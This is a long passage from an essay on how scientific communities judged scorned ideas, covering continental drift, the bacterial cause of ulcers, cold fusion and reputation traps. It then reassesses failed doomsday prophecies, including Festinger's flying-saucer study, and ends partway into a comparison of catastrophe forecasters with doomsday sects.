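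The Earth's magnetic field reverses direction every so often, so if the sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads, its rocks should record the reversals as parallel stripes. Lawrence Morley in Canada and, independently, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain proposed looking for the stripes. Much of the data already existed because the US Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, and by 1966 researchers had confirmed the prediction. Geologists and geophysicists worked out the modern theory of plate tectonics in 1967 and 1968. Wegener, who had proposed drift more than fifty years earlier, had died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930.

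Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but wrong about how and how fast. They ride on plates that include the sea floor, rather than ploughing through it as he supposed. He also wasn't a lone genius, since Daly, Joly and Holmes took his side, as did the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, who published a book of evidence in 1937. Wegener also held a university chair in Austria from 1924.

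The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey was right to defend continental drift when it was unpopular, but wrong about why the continents had separated. He then argued for decades that the Earth was expanding, which would also explain the matching coastlines. Most geologists correctly rejected this idea, though they had been wrong to reject drift.

### Stomach ulcers

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren gained acceptance much sooner than Wegener's supporters, although popular accounts make them sound more persecuted. Peptic ulcers are sores in the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed them on excess acid. In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, had noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach. Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981, and they came to believe that these bacteria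 cause most ulcers and that antibiotics could cure them.

In the legend, the medical profession refused to listen until Marshall drank the bacteria. The journal article *Publish or perish* sums up the reaction as "Nobody believed them." According to Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth*, the medical elite were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an editorial in an Australian medical journal, lists the "inevitable resistance of the medical establishment" among the hallmarks of revolutionary research. The American physician Kimball Atwood attacked the legend in his 2004 essay *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?*, arguing that researchers took up the idea about as fast as the evidence came in.

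The dates mostly support Atwood, as his later Science-Based Medicine post, *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, helps to show. The Perth laboratory at first discarded culture plates that showed no growth within 48 hours, and 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed this way. Nobody threw out the thirty-fifth plate over the Easter holiday of April 1982, and after five days it had colonies. Between April and June, Marshall collected stomach samples from 100 patients. All 13 who had duodenal ulcers carried the organism, which bacteriologists later named *Helicobacter pylori*.

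In January 1983 Marshall submitted these results to a meeting of Australian gastroenterologists, the specialists who treat ulcers. The organisers accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*). That same year, however, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed letters from both men, and microbiologists at a workshop in Brussels were keen to follow up. Some of them then found the bacteria in their own patients (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria II*). *The Lancet* published the full study in 1984, despite negative reports from its referees.

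Thagard, a philosopher of science, compares this to a football play in which the runner goes around the defence, because microbiologists didn't share gastroenterologists' long-held beliefs about acid. Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman." Blaser later became one of the leading researchers on the bacterium.

The sceptics' best argument was that treating acid worked. Atwood points out that drugs which neutralised or reduced acid healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, against about 30 percent for a placebo. When patients stopped taking them, the ulcers usually came back, and the drugs healed them again. The new study had shown only that ulcers and bacteria occur together, and the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall and Warren themselves wrote that a study of this kind couldn't prove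 cause and effect. In Thagard's account, even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting in the mid-1980s thought it lacked support, and they disliked hearing it pushed so hard. Walter Peterson, then one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

Bacterial theories of ulcers also had a poor history. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, describe early researchers who blamed the wrong microbes and whose results others couldn't repeat. Edward Rosenow thought that ulcers came from streptococci in and around the mouth, and advised surgeons to remove the sites of infection. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for showing spiral bacteria.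 Radomski and colleagues searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory, although many philosophers blame the study for steering the field away from the right answer for thirty years.

In July 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria. Within about ten days he had vomited, his breath stank and his stomach was inflamed. He didn't develop an ulcer, although the full title of Discover's article says he gave himself one. The experiment was good evidence that the bacteria cause inflammation, but it didn't show whether they cause ulcers.

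Treatment trials settled that question. From 1985 to 1987, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues studied 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the bacteria. They randomly assigned each patient to an acid-reducing drug or to bismuth, a metal compound that acts against the bacteria, and added either an antibiotic or a placebo. The table compares the patients whose bacteria had gone with those whose bacteria remained.

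| Perth trial | Bacteria gone | Bacteria still present |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed at 10 weeks | 92% | 61% |
| Ulcer back within 12 months | 21% | 84% |
| Active ulcer after seven years | 3% | 20% |

These differences are large, but the researchers had assigned only the treatments, which didn't always clear the infection. Patients who cleared it could have differed from the others in some way that also helped them heal. Critics also objected that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly, and that it darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. Austrian researchers answered the objections to bismuth in 1993 by using two antibiotics without it. Ulcers returned in about 85 percent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, and in fewer than one in ten of those who also took the antibiotics.

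In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel of fourteen people who had not taken sides. They heard 22 researchers, some of them sceptics. Their statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antimicrobial drugs for every ulcer patient who carried the bacteria. The panel was cautious about cause, noting that most infected people never develop an ulcer. Its strongest evidence was that ulcers came back much less often once the bacteria were gone.

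The idea became official advice twelve years after the first culture and six years after the Perth trial appeared in print. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005, long after the argument was over, so counting the years up to the prize makes the resistance look almost twice as long as it was. Practice lagged behind research, though. According to Thagard, many doctors were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs in 1996.

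### The Greek doctor who couldn't prove it

John Lykoudis fits the legend much better. He was a general practitioner in a small Greek town who decided in 1958 that ulcers come from an infection, and he treated them with his own pill of three antibiotics. Atwood's account of him draws on a sympathetic biographical chapter. Lykoudis claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve his pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas in 1968. He died in 1980, two years before Marshall and Warren grew their bacteria.

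Lykoudis may well have been right, and his treatment may have worked. But he never saw the bacteria or grew them, and when officials asked which organism was responsible, he couldn't settle on one. His records do not include the outcome for each patient. David Gorski, an American surgeon writing for Science-Based Medicine, cites the neurologist Steven Novella's view that Lykoudis behaved just like the quacks of his time, so his contemporaries can't be blamed for failing to tell him apart from them.

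Lykoudis behaved better than most quacks in one respect, which was that he asked the authorities to test his pill. In 1967 he proposed a trial to the Greek health minister with 100 patients, half on his pill and half on the usual treatment. He wrote that he understood why the authorities would not approve the pill, but not why they would not test it. Gorski thinks that by modern standards Lykoudis didn't have enough evidence to justify such a trial. But the trial would have been small, and ulcers were common enough to make the result worth having.

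Asking for a trial isn't a sign that a doctor is right, and only the trial can show whether he is. Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, a New York doctor who treated cancer with enzymes, diet and coffee enemas, and who also said for years that he only wanted a proper trial. Gonzalez got one, and researchers reported in 2009 that patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his regimen lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.

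### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of their electrodes was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said their apparatus gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap energy.

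The critics' best argument was that the cells gave off too few neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. A cell producing one watt of heat by fusion would therefore give off about a trillion neutrons every second, enough to kill a person standing next to it within an hour or so. Pons and Fleischmann were unharmed, and they reported millions of times too few neutrons to account for the heat. Supporters had to suppose that fusion in palladium worked differently from any fusion physicists had measured before. That isn't impossible, but showing it would take very good heat measurements.

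In the weeks after the cold fusion announcement, teams at the California Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Britain's Harwell laboratory tried to repeat the experiment and found no convincing sign of fusion. Some other groups reported positive results, but nobody had a procedure that others could follow to get the same result. In November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. It advised against a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments.

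The department looked again in 2004, at the request of people in the field, and consulted 18 reviewers. They split about evenly on whether the extra heat was real. Two thirds of those who considered whether nuclear reactions were taking place did not find the evidence conclusive, and only one was convinced. The department reached much the same overall conclusion as in 1989. Almost all the reviewers thought funders should consider well-designed individual proposals.

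Supporters have an explanation for the failures. Michael McKubre and his colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, ran many experiments in the 1990s. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, they detected extra heat only when the hydrogen packed into the palladium passed a certain threshold, which most people who tried to repeat the work may never have reached. This is a fair reply as long as experimenters measure the hydrogen level separately from the heat. If they judge that a cell has passed the threshold only because it gets hot, no failed experiment can count against the theory.

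Google later spent about $10 million on a new search, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research*. Researchers from several North American universities and a US national laboratory reported in *Nature* that their efforts had "yet to yield any evidence of such an effect" (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*). They had trouble keeping palladium as full of hydrogen as the SRI results seemed to require, because the metal is unstable in that condition. They concluded that continued scepticism was justified but that nobody could rule out the effect until those conditions had been tested properly. The search did produce useful by-products, including nine peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit Cold Case of Cold Fusion*.

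In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published another paper in *Nature*, *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*. The researchers built a small reactor that fires fast deuterium ions at a palladium target, where some of them fuse. Physicists have accepted for decades that an ion beam can cause fusion. The new step was to load more deuterium into the other side of the target with an electric current, as Pons and Fleischmann had done. The group measured the fusion rate by counting neutrons and found that the loading raised it by 15 percent.

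The columnist Philip Ball writes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the result has vindicated the team. He is right about the team's own claim, that hydrogen inside palladium is worth studying whether or not cold fusion exists. But the result doesn't vindicate Pons and Fleischmann, whose cell was supposed to start fusion without a beam. Fusion here depends on a beam of ions, and the extra deuterium gives them more to hit. The reactor used about 15 watts of power and produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion. Still, other laboratories can now try to repeat a well-defined experiment, which cold fusion has lacked since 1989.

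By late 2026, 37 years had passed since the announcement in Utah. That alone isn't evidence that cold fusion is false, since most American geologists rejected drift 37 years after Wegener proposed it. As measurements improved, support for drift came from three independent sources, first fossils, then magnetism in rocks on land, then the sea floor. The effect of antibiotics on ulcers stayed large in trials that answered the critics' objections, while cold fusion has become harder to detect as experimenters have taken more care.

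### The reputation trap

Huw Price, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, thinks this comparison is unfair to cold fusion because so few good scientists have been willing to look at it. In *The cold fusion horizon* (2015), he argues that the subject is in a "reputation trap". Scientists who take it seriously risk losing the respect of colleagues, so most who have a reputation to lose stay away. The work then falls to people who have little standing or who lost theirs by doing it. Others cite the field's low standing as a reason not to read its results, which keeps its reputation bad.

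Price, who does not claim that cold fusion is real, argues that even a small chance that it is justifies an honest check, because wrongly dismissing a cheap, carbon-free source of energy would be far worse than wasting some experiments. In a later essay, *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, he extends the argument to warnings about catastrophic risks from new technology. Scientists who give such warnings can also lose standing for holding strange views, and wrongly ignoring a true warning could do great harm.

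A field in a reputation trap is the mirror image of a self-sealing belief, because its members have arranged things so that they never meet evidence against their view. The trap makes scientists' silence about an idea weaker evidence against it, but neither silence nor ridicule is evidence in its favour.

There is some evidence that the trap exists. *Cold fusion remains elusive* (Greshko, 2019) describes the Google project as a stealth effort, and its members worked for years before telling the public. Thomas Schenkel, one of its leaders, felt the need to say that scientists shouldn't be afraid to look into areas that others may have written off. But the project also shows that people can escape the trap. A wealthy company hired scientists with good reputations, they published in a leading journal, and nobody drove them out of science.

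Their findings don't help Price's case much, and neither does one of his own examples. In 2015 he argued that Andrea Rossi's claims deserved more attention. Rossi, an Italian inventor, said his device produced large amounts of heat from nickel and hydrogen. In 2016 Industrial Heat, the American company that had licensed the device, announced that it had tried for over three years to confirm his results and failed. Price can fairly answer that this was the kind of check he had asked for.

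By his argument, any scorned idea that promises a large enough benefit is worth checking, including perpetual motion machines. Nobody can pay to check them all, so funders have to estimate how likely each idea is to be right. Lykoudis's proposal would have been a good choice because it was cheap to test and the drugs were already in use. Cold fusion has been expensive to test because a negative result always leaves open the possibility that it works under conditions nobody has reached.

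### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because it persuades them. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying what happens to a field when one of its leading scientists dies early.

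"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen by measures such as funding, citations and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 452 died while still active in research. The study used software that matches papers by subject to identify the small fields each scientist had worked in. It then compared the fields of scientists who had died with similar fields whose elite scientists were still alive, before and after the death. Because an early death has little to do with how a field is going, the comparison is close to an experiment.

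After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 20 percent relative to the comparison fields. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8 to 9 percent. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of them came from outside the field, so the growth did not come mainly from old rivals.

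The stars had rarely blocked anyone directly, and few were editing journals or sitting on funding panels when they died. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. The growth was smaller in fields where the star's collaborators were closely knit or controlled funding and publication, so a group can keep outsiders away even after its leader dies.

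These results support people who say that eminent scientists hold back other approaches. The ulcer and drift cases are similar, in that much of the decisive work came from people outside the main group of experts. But the study offers little support to someone who claims to be a persecuted visionary. An increase of 8 or 9 percent is modest, and the study measured citations, which are not the same as truth. The papers it counted had also all been published, and the scientists it covered had mostly kept quiet while the star was alive, so they had not been rejected. Nor can the study show how often an idea that a field has actively rejected turns out to be right.

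### Why nobody has counted the failures

Knowing the base rate at which scorned ideas prove right would be more useful than any number of stories. Gorski says the vast majority of people who compare themselves to Galileo are cranks. He is very probably right, but he gives no count, and no good one exists.

Rejected ideas are poorly documented. Even for Lykoudis, whom later events made famous among specialists, no copy survives of the paper that the American journal turned down. The Australian meeting that rejected Marshall's submission in 1983 also rejected seven others, and they don't appear in any account of the affair. This is survivorship bias again, and reading more history can't fix it, because historians also choose their subjects partly by what happened later.

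It is also hard to say when an idea has finally failed. Someone counting failed ideas in 1950 would have included continental drift, and someone counting today has to decide whether to include cold fusion. Counting only settled cases leaves out the newest ideas, which are the ones people want to judge.

Judging these cases also requires deciding what counts as one idea. Wegener claimed that the continents had moved, proposed two forces that moved them and estimated their speeds, but only the first claim was right. Geologists could count his theory as one success, or as one success and several failures. Rosenow's theory that germs from the mouth cause ulcers was false, but he was right that ulcers often involve bacteria. A generous grader could call him an early visionary, although his advice led to needless surgery. Atwood mentions psychiatrists of the same period who blamed insanity on bacteria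 in the mouth and approved the removal of teeth, tonsils and even colons. No later researcher proved a similar idea right, so hardly anyone remembers them as bold thinkers.

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Other journals published most of the ones these three rejected. The three had turned down the 14 papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them without asking a referee. Overall, though, the papers they rejected earned fewer citations than the ones they accepted. A rejected author could truthfully say that the best work often gets rejected, but would have been wrong to take the rejection as a good sign.

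## Groups whose prophecies failed: the 1954 flying-saucer believers and others

A religious group that names the day on which the world will end finds out on that day whether it was right, whereas scientists can argue for decades about whether a rejected idea has failed. Psychologists and sociologists have therefore studied such groups to learn what people do when a belief for which they have made large sacrifices turns out to be false. The best-known study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, convinced many readers that believers become more committed after a prophecy fails. In 2025 an independent scholar, Thomas Kelly, compared the book with Festinger's own papers and concluded that its main claims were false.

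### The flood that didn't come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she predicted from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her main supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger and his colleagues read about the prediction in a Chicago newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

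According to *When Prophecy Fails*, Martin's followers made little effort to win converts before the predicted flood and turned most reporters away. On the night of 20 December they waited at her house for a saucer, which did not come at any of several appointed times. Early the next morning Martin wrote out a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers then telephoned reporters with the news.

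The psychologists had expected something like this. When people hold two ideas that conflict, they feel a discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance, and they try to reduce it. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can't easily decide that it was nonsense, but he can look for converts, since each one makes the belief seem truer.

*When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) lists five conditions that must be met for the theory to apply. The believers must hold the belief deeply and act on it, and they must have done things because of it that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and the evidence that it has failed must be undeniable. The believers must also have one another's support. When all five conditions are met, failure should strengthen their belief and increase their recruiting.

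A year later, Festinger made the case a leading example in his general theory of dissonance. Some scholars of the New Testament used it to explain why the first Christians preached so energetically after the crucifixion. The idea of "evaporative cooling", that a group becomes more extreme as its doubters leave, also draws on the case.

### What Kelly found in Festinger's papers

The claim that the group recruited more after its prophecy failed depends on it having recruited less before. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) presents a good deal of evidence that the group was already recruiting hard. From April 1954, Martin's messages included instructions to gather friends and "spread the news", and Lillian Laughead sent out copies of her writings. In August Charles Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists reported that apparently none of them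 printed his letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a second letter in October. Riecken's private notes for 18 December, three days before the flood was due, mention "a great deal of proselytizing". Festinger and Schachter described Charles Laughead telling five teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, a number he called "pretty select".

Kelly also compares how the psychologists handled two of Martin's visitors. Early in December a man came to her house to sell cemetery plots, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, after the first predicted saucer had failed to arrive, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The psychologists treated the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as an example of how hard the group was now recruiting.

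Festinger's papers also give a different account of that night. Martin's followers had decided early that Riecken was spiritually important, and he played along. They called him Brother Henry, and Martin told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God". When the saucers failed to come, Riecken pressed the others to admit that the prophecy had failed, and he mocked Martin's first attempt at a new message. He then walked out, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help.

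When a man he took for a holy messenger begged him for reassurance, Laughead answered with a long speech. He said he had given up almost everything and "I can't afford to doubt." The newspapers, he claimed, were crucifying him just as others had crucified Jesus, and "it's the same pattern". His speech is a very pure form of the persecuted-visionary story.

Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began writing the message that the group's light had saved the world. Her explanation is a textbook immunizing strategy, and it came after strong encouragement from a psychologist who was there to see whether the believers would keep believing.

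Other observers interfered too. Liz Williams, a paid observer, won over the Laugheads by describing a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin then cited the mysterious arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of her teaching. Williams later faked messages from aliens for a woman in the Michigan group. When a psychologist came to check whether the Laughead children were neglected, Williams told her about the study, and university officials told the psychologist to drop the matter.

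Belief in the new message seems to have lasted only days. A paid observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. Martin soon fled the Chicago area because she risked being sent to a mental hospital, and the group broke up. In 1955 she told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy, or of the message that explained its failure, in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled. Yet Festinger and his colleagues wrote in 1956 that she and the Laugheads had come through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

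Festinger also changed the story between his two books. In the 1956 book, 33 people came to the meetings in Michigan. Eight were heavily committed, and eighteen could "hardly be called members". In 1957 he described a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely". The two counts may not cover the same people, but the later version omits the followers who, according to the earlier one, left before the last deadline.

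### How much of the study is left

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the researchers deliberately misled readers. His evidence is strongest on recruiting, because their own notes record so much of it before the predicted date. It is also strong on their interference with the group, which they had played down. He is less convincing when he says that belief died.

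In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies UFO beliefs, objects that Kelly focuses too much on recruiting. He says Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers after 1954 and went on to study alien messages in Latin America. Kelly answers that Martin and the Laugheads believed in aliens before they met, so this doesn't show that they kept believing the failed prophecy. Festinger's team used the same standard for the Millerites, the American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, and didn't expect them to give up Christianity when he failed to appear.

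That is a fair answer, but Martin's "recantation" was only partial. When she denied having expected a physical rescue, Charles Laughead added that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which saves the prophecy by giving it a new meaning. Martin also kept predicting floods, though she had long since stopped giving dates by the time J. Gordon Melton, an American scholar of religion, wrote *Spiritualization and reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985). He opened the article with one of her recent messages, in which floods "shall be as raging torrents".

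Some readers of Kelly's paper have pointed out that the psychologists' conduct fits their theory. The psychologists made a bold prediction, committed heavily to it, and responded to contrary events by persuading others that they were right. The parallel is loose, because Martin's prophecy failed in front of reporters, while the evidence against the psychologists lay in a closed archive and publishing could advance their careers. Treating the study's collapse as confirmation of its theory would also make the theory impossible to disprove. The better defence of cognitive dissonance is that psychologists have tested it in many laboratory experiments that don't depend on Martin's case.

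Kelly says that if Festinger was right, the reappraisal of his book may be slow. Callahan (2026), in *The Appeal of the Irrational*, still uses Martin's group to show that believers who stay after a failure become more committed.

### Other groups that set a date

Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere had already failed to find it. In 1962 Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group, which they called the Church of the True Word, whose prophet had led them to expect nuclear war. On 4 July, 135 members went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. They came out saying that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. Waiting reporters gave the members an easy chance to preach, but they did not try to win converts. Balch and colleagues doubt that the members' faith was as firm as it sounded, because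 Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event, and members of unusual religions often hide their doubts from outsiders.

Balch and colleagues observed a failed prophecy as it happened. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a breakaway Baha'i sect and predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. They had gone into debt to build them, some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and Jensen had staked all his teachings on the date. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions and had recruited eagerly for years.

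In the main shelter, 5:55 passed without comment. At about 8:30 a large group went out to a restaurant, where they ate mostly in silence and nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May. He pointed out that Noah, according to the Koran, had also needed three predictions, but he later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". On 16 May he brought a box of his books to a meeting and urged his followers to hand them out all over town, but nobody took any.

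About 80 people had come to the group's feast on the eve of the predicted war, though some of them were only friends and relatives. Thirty-six came on 16 May, and eleven on 27 September. All the believers in Arkansas and most of those in Colorado and Wyoming left the faith. In Missoula only four committed members had left after six months, but the others hardly recruited that summer. Some who had seemed firm believers now insisted they had always been sceptical.

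Jensen's followers took the failure much harder than Martin's, which Balch and colleagues attribute to the groups' circumstances. Martin's followers were mostly in one house when the prophecy failed. She gave them an explanation within hours, and they had to defend it together in front of reporters. People who act as believers in public tend to recommit to the belief. Jensen's followers were scattered among several shelters and their own homes, and they heard his explanations late and by word of mouth. This is a plausible account of how a leader can hold a group together for a few days. But Balch and colleagues relied on the 1956 book for their account of Martin's group, so some of the difference they set out to explain may never have existed.

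The Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger case, with important dates in 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. Kelly cites two studies, by Joseph Zygmunt (1970) and Richard Singelenberg (1989), which found that the Witnesses' recruiting suffered after failed dates. *How Prophecy Succeeds* attributes the changes in their dates more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. That is possible, but a group has most reason to reread its chronology just after a date has passed, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

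### Do such groups usually survive?

The claim that failure leads to more recruiting has therefore held up poorly, but many scholars of religion kept a weaker version, that most groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton argued that outsiders see only the date, whereas members also have friends, rituals and a whole system of belief, which can last even when the prophecy fails. He wrote that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because members soon decide that it came true in some way nobody could see, a process he called spiritualization.

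Some groups explained a failed prophecy by saying that an unseen spiritual event had taken place. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, an English prophet aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child. She had a false pregnancy and died, and a follower explained that God had taken the child to heaven straight from the womb. The Universal Link, a network that began in England in the 1960s, expected a great revelation through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. A year later one of its leading members wrote that there had been a great outpouring of spiritual energy. When Christ did not return on 22 October 1844 as the Millerites expected, one of them, Hiram Edson, concluded that Christ had instead entered a new part of the heavenly sanctuary that day. Edson's followers became the Seventh-day Adventists, who now have millions of members.

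Lorne Dawson's 1999 review of the field also found that many groups survive. Kelly disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), arguing that most often the groups in published case studies came to an end. According to Kelly, two of the five groups that Melton presented as survivors broke up immediately, another lost much of its membership, and nobody can trace what became of a fourth. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson also included a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, which no longer existed according to his own source.

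Kelly's other objection is survivorship bias. Suppose 100 sects set a date and only 20 outlast it. The survivors are easy to find because they have buildings and archives, so scholars study 18 of them but only 6 of the 80 that collapsed. Their reviews then show a survival rate of 75 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but the bias must run in this direction whenever a scholar starts from groups that still exist. Researchers avoid this bias if they join a group before its date. In the two cases where researchers did so, Martin's group dissolved and Jensen's shrank badly.

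Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and Kelly relies on the same small, uneven collection of studies as everyone else. The two sides also define survival differently, so Melton could count Jensen's sect as having survived while Kelly could count it as having collapsed. The sect had almost no active members by the autumn of 1980, but teaching gradually resumed, and Balch was still writing about it in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997).

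Kelly suggests that groups survive more often when they base a prophecy on a source many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they depend on one person's revelations. A Millerite who lost faith in William Miller's dates could still believe in the Bible, but Martin's followers had relied on her revelations alone. The Adventists also stopped setting dates, and they now teach that nobody can know the day Christ will return. A group may survive by giving up the part of its belief that could be proved false, so its survival is poor evidence that it was early rather than wrong.

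### The Camping experiment

It is hard to tell how sure believers are from what they say. They may exaggerate to please their friends, or afterwards remember doubts they never had, as some of Jensen's followers may have done. Four economists found a way around this problem in 2011, when Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, was predicting that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May. Everyone else would suffer for five months until the universe ended. His network, Family Radio, paid for about 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries to spread the warning.

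Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, reasoned that a true believer would expect money to be worthless to him after 21 May. In the two weeks before that date, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in California and showed people a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. Each person privately circled every amount he would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Coin tosses then decided whether his choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball. A person who had circled the amount on it got a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else got a cheque for $5 straight away.

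Under these rules, it is in a person's interest to answer honestly. The marks don't affect which ball comes up, only whether the person takes the amount on it or the $5. Someone who fails to circle an amount he would prefer to the $5 can only lose by it.

For comparison, the economists made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco. The Adventists also expected the Second Coming, and on average gave it about a 40 percent chance of happening in their lifetimes, but very few believed in Camping's date. If the Adventists chose sensibly, Camping's followers probably didn't refuse the money because they were confused by the task or distrusted the researchers.

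| | Family Radio followers | Seventh-day Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 23 | 29 |
| Smallest later sum preferred to $5 now (median) | $500 or more | $7 |
| Smallest later sum preferred to $5 now (average) | at least $487 | about $20 |

All but one of the Family Radio followers turned down every later amount below $500, and the exception turned down every amount below $200. To estimate how sure they were, let p be the probability that a person gives to life going on as usual after 21 May. The typical Adventist valued $7 in four weeks the same as $5 now, so a later dollar is worth 5/7 of a dollar, or about 71 cents, even to someone who expects the world to continue. An offer of $500 is then worth 5/7 × 500 × p, or about 357p. A person who prefers $5 now must think that p is below 5 ÷ 357, or 1.4 percent. By this measure, the followers were at least 98.6 percent sure that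 the world as they knew it was about to end.

This is much better evidence of sincerity than an interview, because the choices were private and a false answer cost money, though not very much. Coin tosses gave the choice a 6 percent chance of counting for some people and a 50 percent chance for others. Someone who refused every later sum gave up about $4 on average in the 6 percent group and about $37 in the 50 percent group. The followers who stood to lose $37 were just as firm as those who stood to lose $4, which makes it less likely that they were paying to avoid admitting doubts to themselves. The economists wanted to offer thousands of dollars, but ethics rules prevented it.

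The sample was small, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the offer looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath. These people were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have made the group seem more certain than it was.

Camping's followers were sincere and wrong, so sincerity doesn't help in judging a forecast. Their certainty also left them unprepared when the date passed. The economists read 1,538 messages posted on an online forum in the month before and the month after 21 May. About two hours after the expected moment, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Eight other posts soon followed in support. When midnight passed there too, somebody pointed out that the essay hadn't allowed for daylight saving time. Members kept making corrections like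 this until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place.

### Comparing forecasters with sects

The first problem with comparing people who warn of catastrophe to doomsday sects, as critics often do, is that the two can treat dates very differently. Camping named a single day and allowed no doubt about it, so by 22 May, judging by the missed date alone, his followers should have stopped believing altogether. A forecaster who gives an even chance of an event by 2040 has made a much weaker claim. If 2041 arrives without the event, a listener should be less confident but needn't give up the belief.

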